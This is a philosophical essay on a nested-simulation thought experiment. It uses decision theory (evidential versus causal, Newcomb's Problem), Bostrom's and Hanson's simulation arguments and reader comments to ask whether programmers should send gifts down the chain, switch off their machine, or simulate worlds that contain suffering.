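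In *evidential decision theory*, one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. If an evidential decision theorist gives, she learns that any people above her are giving too, and can expect about 99. If she keeps, she can expect 0, so she gives. She needn't be confident that anyone is above her. If her chance of being at the top is *q*, her expected gain from giving is 100(1 − *q*) − 1, which is positive as long as *q* is below 99 per cent. Even in a chain of two levels, where *q* is 50 per cent, she can expect 49.

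This is close to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither betrayed. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the dilemma is the same problem as Newcomb's Problem, in which a person gets a closed box and can also take a visible thousand dollars. The box contains a million only if a predictor foresaw that they would leave the thousand. One way to predict someone's choice is to put a copy of them in the same position and watch. If the two prisoners are doubles, each is such a copy of the other. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis's claim against a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

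Lewis thought one should take the thousand. Leslie (1991) complained that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If Leslie throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too, so Leslie can make sure that the other bird dies. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for getting things done. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that two players who must choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect, and that both cooperating is better.

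A causal decision theorist can accept that the choices will match and still keep her gift. In a chain where everyone gives, each person would have been better off by 1 if they alone had kept their gift. But in an exact chain nobody is ever the only one to keep it, and people who reason this way all end up with 0. The evidential answer seems more attractive here than in most versions of Newcomb's Problem, because the choices match perfectly and the programmers have already seen this happen with the cube.

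A much less exact match would be enough. Suppose the people above make the same choice as the programmers with probability *r*, and ignore the small chance of being at the top. Giving is then worth 100*r* − 1 and keeping is worth 100(1 − *r*), so an evidential decision theorist gives whenever *r* is above 50.5 per cent. The blogger Philosophy Bear uses this looser resemblance to make what he calls a modest case against mistreating simulated people. If we live in a simulation, our simulators may well be our descendants and share our values, so if we abuse the people we simulate, that would be evidence that our own simulators are willing to abuse us.

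### When the top level finds out

The payoffs above assume that nobody knows their level. After one round of gifts, the people in level 0 have received nothing, so they know there is no level above them. Another gift would lower their payoff by 1 without giving them any reason to expect a gift from above, so they stop giving if they care only about themselves.

The people in level 1 receive nothing in round 2, so they stop in round 3. Level 2 then receives nothing in round 3, and its people stop in round 4. If everyone is a self-interested evidential decision theorist, the payoffs are as follows:

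| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Round 2 | 0 | −1 | 99 | 99 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 99 |
| Total so far | −1 | 98 | 197 | 297 |

People at level *n* receive gifts for *n* rounds, give for one more round without getting anything back, and then stop. In an endless chain, people at every level eventually stop giving, but at any time people at some levels are still giving.

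The programmers could try to prevent this by adopting a rule, before the first round, that they will give money every round, whatever happens. They all have good reason to agree then, because each is very unlikely to be at the top. But once the people in level 0 see their empty room, following the rule only costs them money. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a plan that was worth adopting but is no longer worth following.

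Something worse than a slow loss of gifts could also happen. The people in level 0 can end every other world in the chain by switching off one machine, and they have no one above them in the chain to fear. The argument from self-interest therefore fails for the two people everyone else depends on.

### Simulators who may be simulated

The people in level 0 can't rule out that they are themselves simulated, by a world with a different history. Bostrom used this kind of uncertainty in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the 2003 paper that set out the simulation argument. He compared simulators to gods, since they created the world their subjects see, can break its laws and can watch everything in it. But most of these gods would have more powerful gods over them. If nobody can be sure that they aren't simulated, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them,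 perhaps on moral grounds and perhaps in an afterlife. Even unsimulated people would then have a reason to behave well. Everyone else could therefore expect better behaviour from their own simulators, which would give them more reason to behave well too, in what Bostrom called a "truly virtuous circle".

A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, which doesn't need identical copies. Bostrom's simulators watch what people do and then respond, so good behaviour could cause the reward. If a kind act sacrifices 1 unit of value and the reward is worth 100, the act is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the reward by more than 1 percentage point.

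That chance is hard to estimate. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) called the circle "rather tenuous" because it depends on guesses about the simulators' motives as well as on the possibility that we are in a simulation. A reader commenting on the Slate Star Codex post *Don't Fear The Simulators* compared the situation to having a God without revelation, and pointed out that the simulators might be religious traditionalists who disapprove of things we think harmless. Tim and his colleague don't have this problem with the people directly above them, who approve of exactly the same things, but the people in level 0 have it, because any simulators they have are strangers.

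*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) continues Bostrom's line of thought. It argues that the strong should protect the weak, including weaker countries and animals as well as people, because the strong may be in a simulation that tests whether they do.

Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, started from an early version of Bostrom's paper and gave nearly the opposite advice. Simulating everything in detail takes a lot of computation, so simulators may run only the parts that interest them, and only while they stay interested. Hanson's example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, with a guest from the future. Someone in that simulation would have less reason to save for retirement, because the world will end with the party, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia would not exist. If many simulations are short, and many of the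 people in them are crude fakes, then a chance of being in one is a reason to live more for today and care less about others. Hanson also recommended being entertaining and keeping famous people happy, since a visitor from the future might be playing one of them. But he allowed that we should live praiseworthy lives if our descendants like to play a moral God.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree mostly about what simulators are like. Bostrom's reward good conduct, while most of Hanson's want entertainment or an answer to a historical question. Hanson noted that nearly all of his advice stops applying if every simulation faithfully reproduces the whole of history, as the simulations in the story do. The programmers have built a complete universe from the Big Bang onwards, so they know that Ethiopia exists and that its people are as real as they are. They have no reason to care less about anybody,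 but they have some reason to live for today, since somebody above could switch off their world at any time.

### Prudence and kindness

One commenter on the Slate Star Codex post complained that Bostrom's circle was merely a feedback loop, no more virtuous than any other, because a god who is kind only when another god is watching is just being prudent. Another replied that the circle was never meant to supply an objective morality, and that people are often kind to strangers in the hope of kindness in return. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, who was writing about incentives, but it doesn't help anyone in level 1 if the people in level 0 decide they have no incentive to be kind.

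A better reason to treat simulated people well is that they matter in themselves, which is unusually hard for the programmers to deny. The cube shows Tim that he lives in a simulation, and he knows he can feel pain, so simulated people can feel pain. The people on his screen have the same brains and the same past, so they presumably feel it too. Tim's own experience settles whether a simulated brain can be conscious, which philosophers have argued about for decades. Only the people in level 0 lack this proof. They would hear the people in level 1 use it, but could still doubt that those people were conscious.

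If the people below matter, the two decision theories no longer conflict. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 100, so even a causal decision theorist gives if she cares about the receiver more than one-hundredth as much as she cares about herself. People in level 0 have the same reason to give as everyone else, and the gifts continue after the first round.

How much the programmers owe is less clear. Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator whose subject accuses her of mistreating him. She asks whether he would prefer never to have existed. He says no, but adds that she could have made things much better. She answers that her computing budget is limited, that she gets it only because her simulation serves some purpose, and that she has made sure every life in it is worth living. Philosophy Bear thinks this is at least a coherent defence. Tim and his colleague couldn't offer it, because their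 machine has no limits. Once the simulation has reached the present and they have seen what they wanted, they could cure every disease in level 1 before going home, and if the programmers at every level did the same, only the people in level 0 would still be ill.

Philosophy Bear also concludes that simulators owe the people they simulate the truth about their situation, though a fairly modest reason would excuse them from telling it. By that standard the programmers have behaved well towards their simulated counterparts, because making a cube appear out of nowhere shows them fairly clearly that they are in a simulation, but the programmers have told nobody else in that world.

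### Switching off the machine

A level keeps running only while every level above it keeps its machine on. If the people at all levels switch off their machines at once, only level 0 remains. If everyone except the people in level 0 does this, levels 0 and 1 remain, because level 0 is still running level 1 but the people in level 1 have switched off level 2. If only the people in level 3 switch off their machine, levels 0 to 3 remain and an infinite number of worlds disappear.

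Nobody can end their own world by switching off their own machine. A causal decision theorist who cared only about herself could therefore switch it off without fear, but an evidential decision theorist would consider doing so terrible news, because her exact copies above would be doing the same. One LessWrong reader first saw no point in switching off, then realised that the only effective choice is the one made at the top level.

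Readers mainly disagreed about whether turning the machine off would kill anybody. One thought the programmers could do it safely, because the top level would survive, everybody has an identical copy there, and nobody would notice a change. Another objected that the people in the lower levels would cease to exist, and that the top level might be so different that it contained no copies of them. A third argued that even if the levels started out identical, people in the top level had since had slightly different experiences, so turning the machine off would remove people who existed nowhere else.

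The defender of switching off replied that the differences were only a few days old, so being switched off would at worst be like waking up with no memory of those days. He then considered a case where the people in level 1 and below see proof that they are in a simulation, get scared and turn off their machines. From their point of view, he claimed, they forget the last day and find themselves in level 0, and "no one dies". He soon realized he had overlooked that level 1 would survive too, leaving two versions of everyone, one simulated and one not.

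His claim depends on a theory of what a person is. If you survive as long as somebody with nearly all your memories and character does, then losing the copy in level 2 is a kind of amnesia. If you are one particular stream of experience, then the stream in level 2 stops, and a very similar one continues elsewhere without gaining anything. The person in level 0 has no gap in his memory, because he lived his own version of that day without the cube.

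Even on the reader's theory, switching off a world gets worse with time, so the amnesia argument is most plausible in the first few minutes. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post made the same point about simulators who restore a world from a backup: the older the backup, the less of you survives, and nothing of you survives if it dates from before your birth. Suppose the programmers leave the machine on for ten years after the cube. By then, news of the cube has changed when people meet and have children, so level 1 is full of nine-year-olds who have no counterparts in level 0. Switching off level 1 would kill those children on any theory of identity.

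Whether extra copies add value is a separate question. Philosophy Bear suggests what he calls diversity utilitarianism, on which two identical happy people may be worth little more than one. An endless series of identical worlds would then be worth about as much as a single world, and losing the duplicates would be a small loss. A utilitarian who counts every person fully would consider the loss infinite. Epicurus, who held that death does not harm the person who dies, might have seen no harm to the victims in either case. Philosophy Bear thinks that most people would reject this on reflection, because it would allow the programmers to end infinitely many worlds to save electricity.

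One reader preferred to run the simulation to its end, so that everybody in it could live out their lives before the machine shut down. That avoids killing anyone, but the programmers could then no longer help them.

### Running worlds that contain suffering

Before the programmers begin to worry about the people below, they have already simulated the whole of human history, including every famine and plague, to see whether it would work. This is the most questionable thing they do in the story. Because the chain of simulations is endless, each death in that history happened infinitely many times.

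Bostrom doubted that advanced civilisations would all prohibit such simulations because of the suffering in them. We tend to think it very good that the human race exists, so it isn't obvious that creating another one is wrong, and a ban would also need a society able to enforce it. This is a reasonable defence of creating a world like ours when the alternative is nothing, but it is weaker when the creator could have made a happier world just as easily. The programmers needed the real history, including its suffering, to find themselves on the screen, but their curiosity is a weak justification for making people suffer through events like the Black Death again.

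One LessWrong reader imagined a program that runs every possible program, which would make the problem much worse. It would create happy lives as well as tortured ones, but few people would accept that as compensation. Running everything would also undermine the case for kindness afterwards, because for each world in which somebody sends a gift, the program would also run one in which the same person keeps it.

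The reader thought that merely looking up the results in an infinite table would be no more evil than a library book about genocide. Others on LessWrong doubted that the difference was so great. A table of a person's responses needs an entry for every possible sequence of past events, because people remember things. A hundred yes-or-no events require 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One reader argued that a table whose entries depend on past events has a form of memory, and that nobody had shown why it couldn't be conscious.

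The obvious way to fill in the table is to simulate the people and record what they do. If the table is made this way, the tortured people have already suffered by the time it is complete, and looking them up afterwards does no further harm. The library book is harmless because its author could describe a genocide without working out, moment by moment, what went on in the victims' brains.
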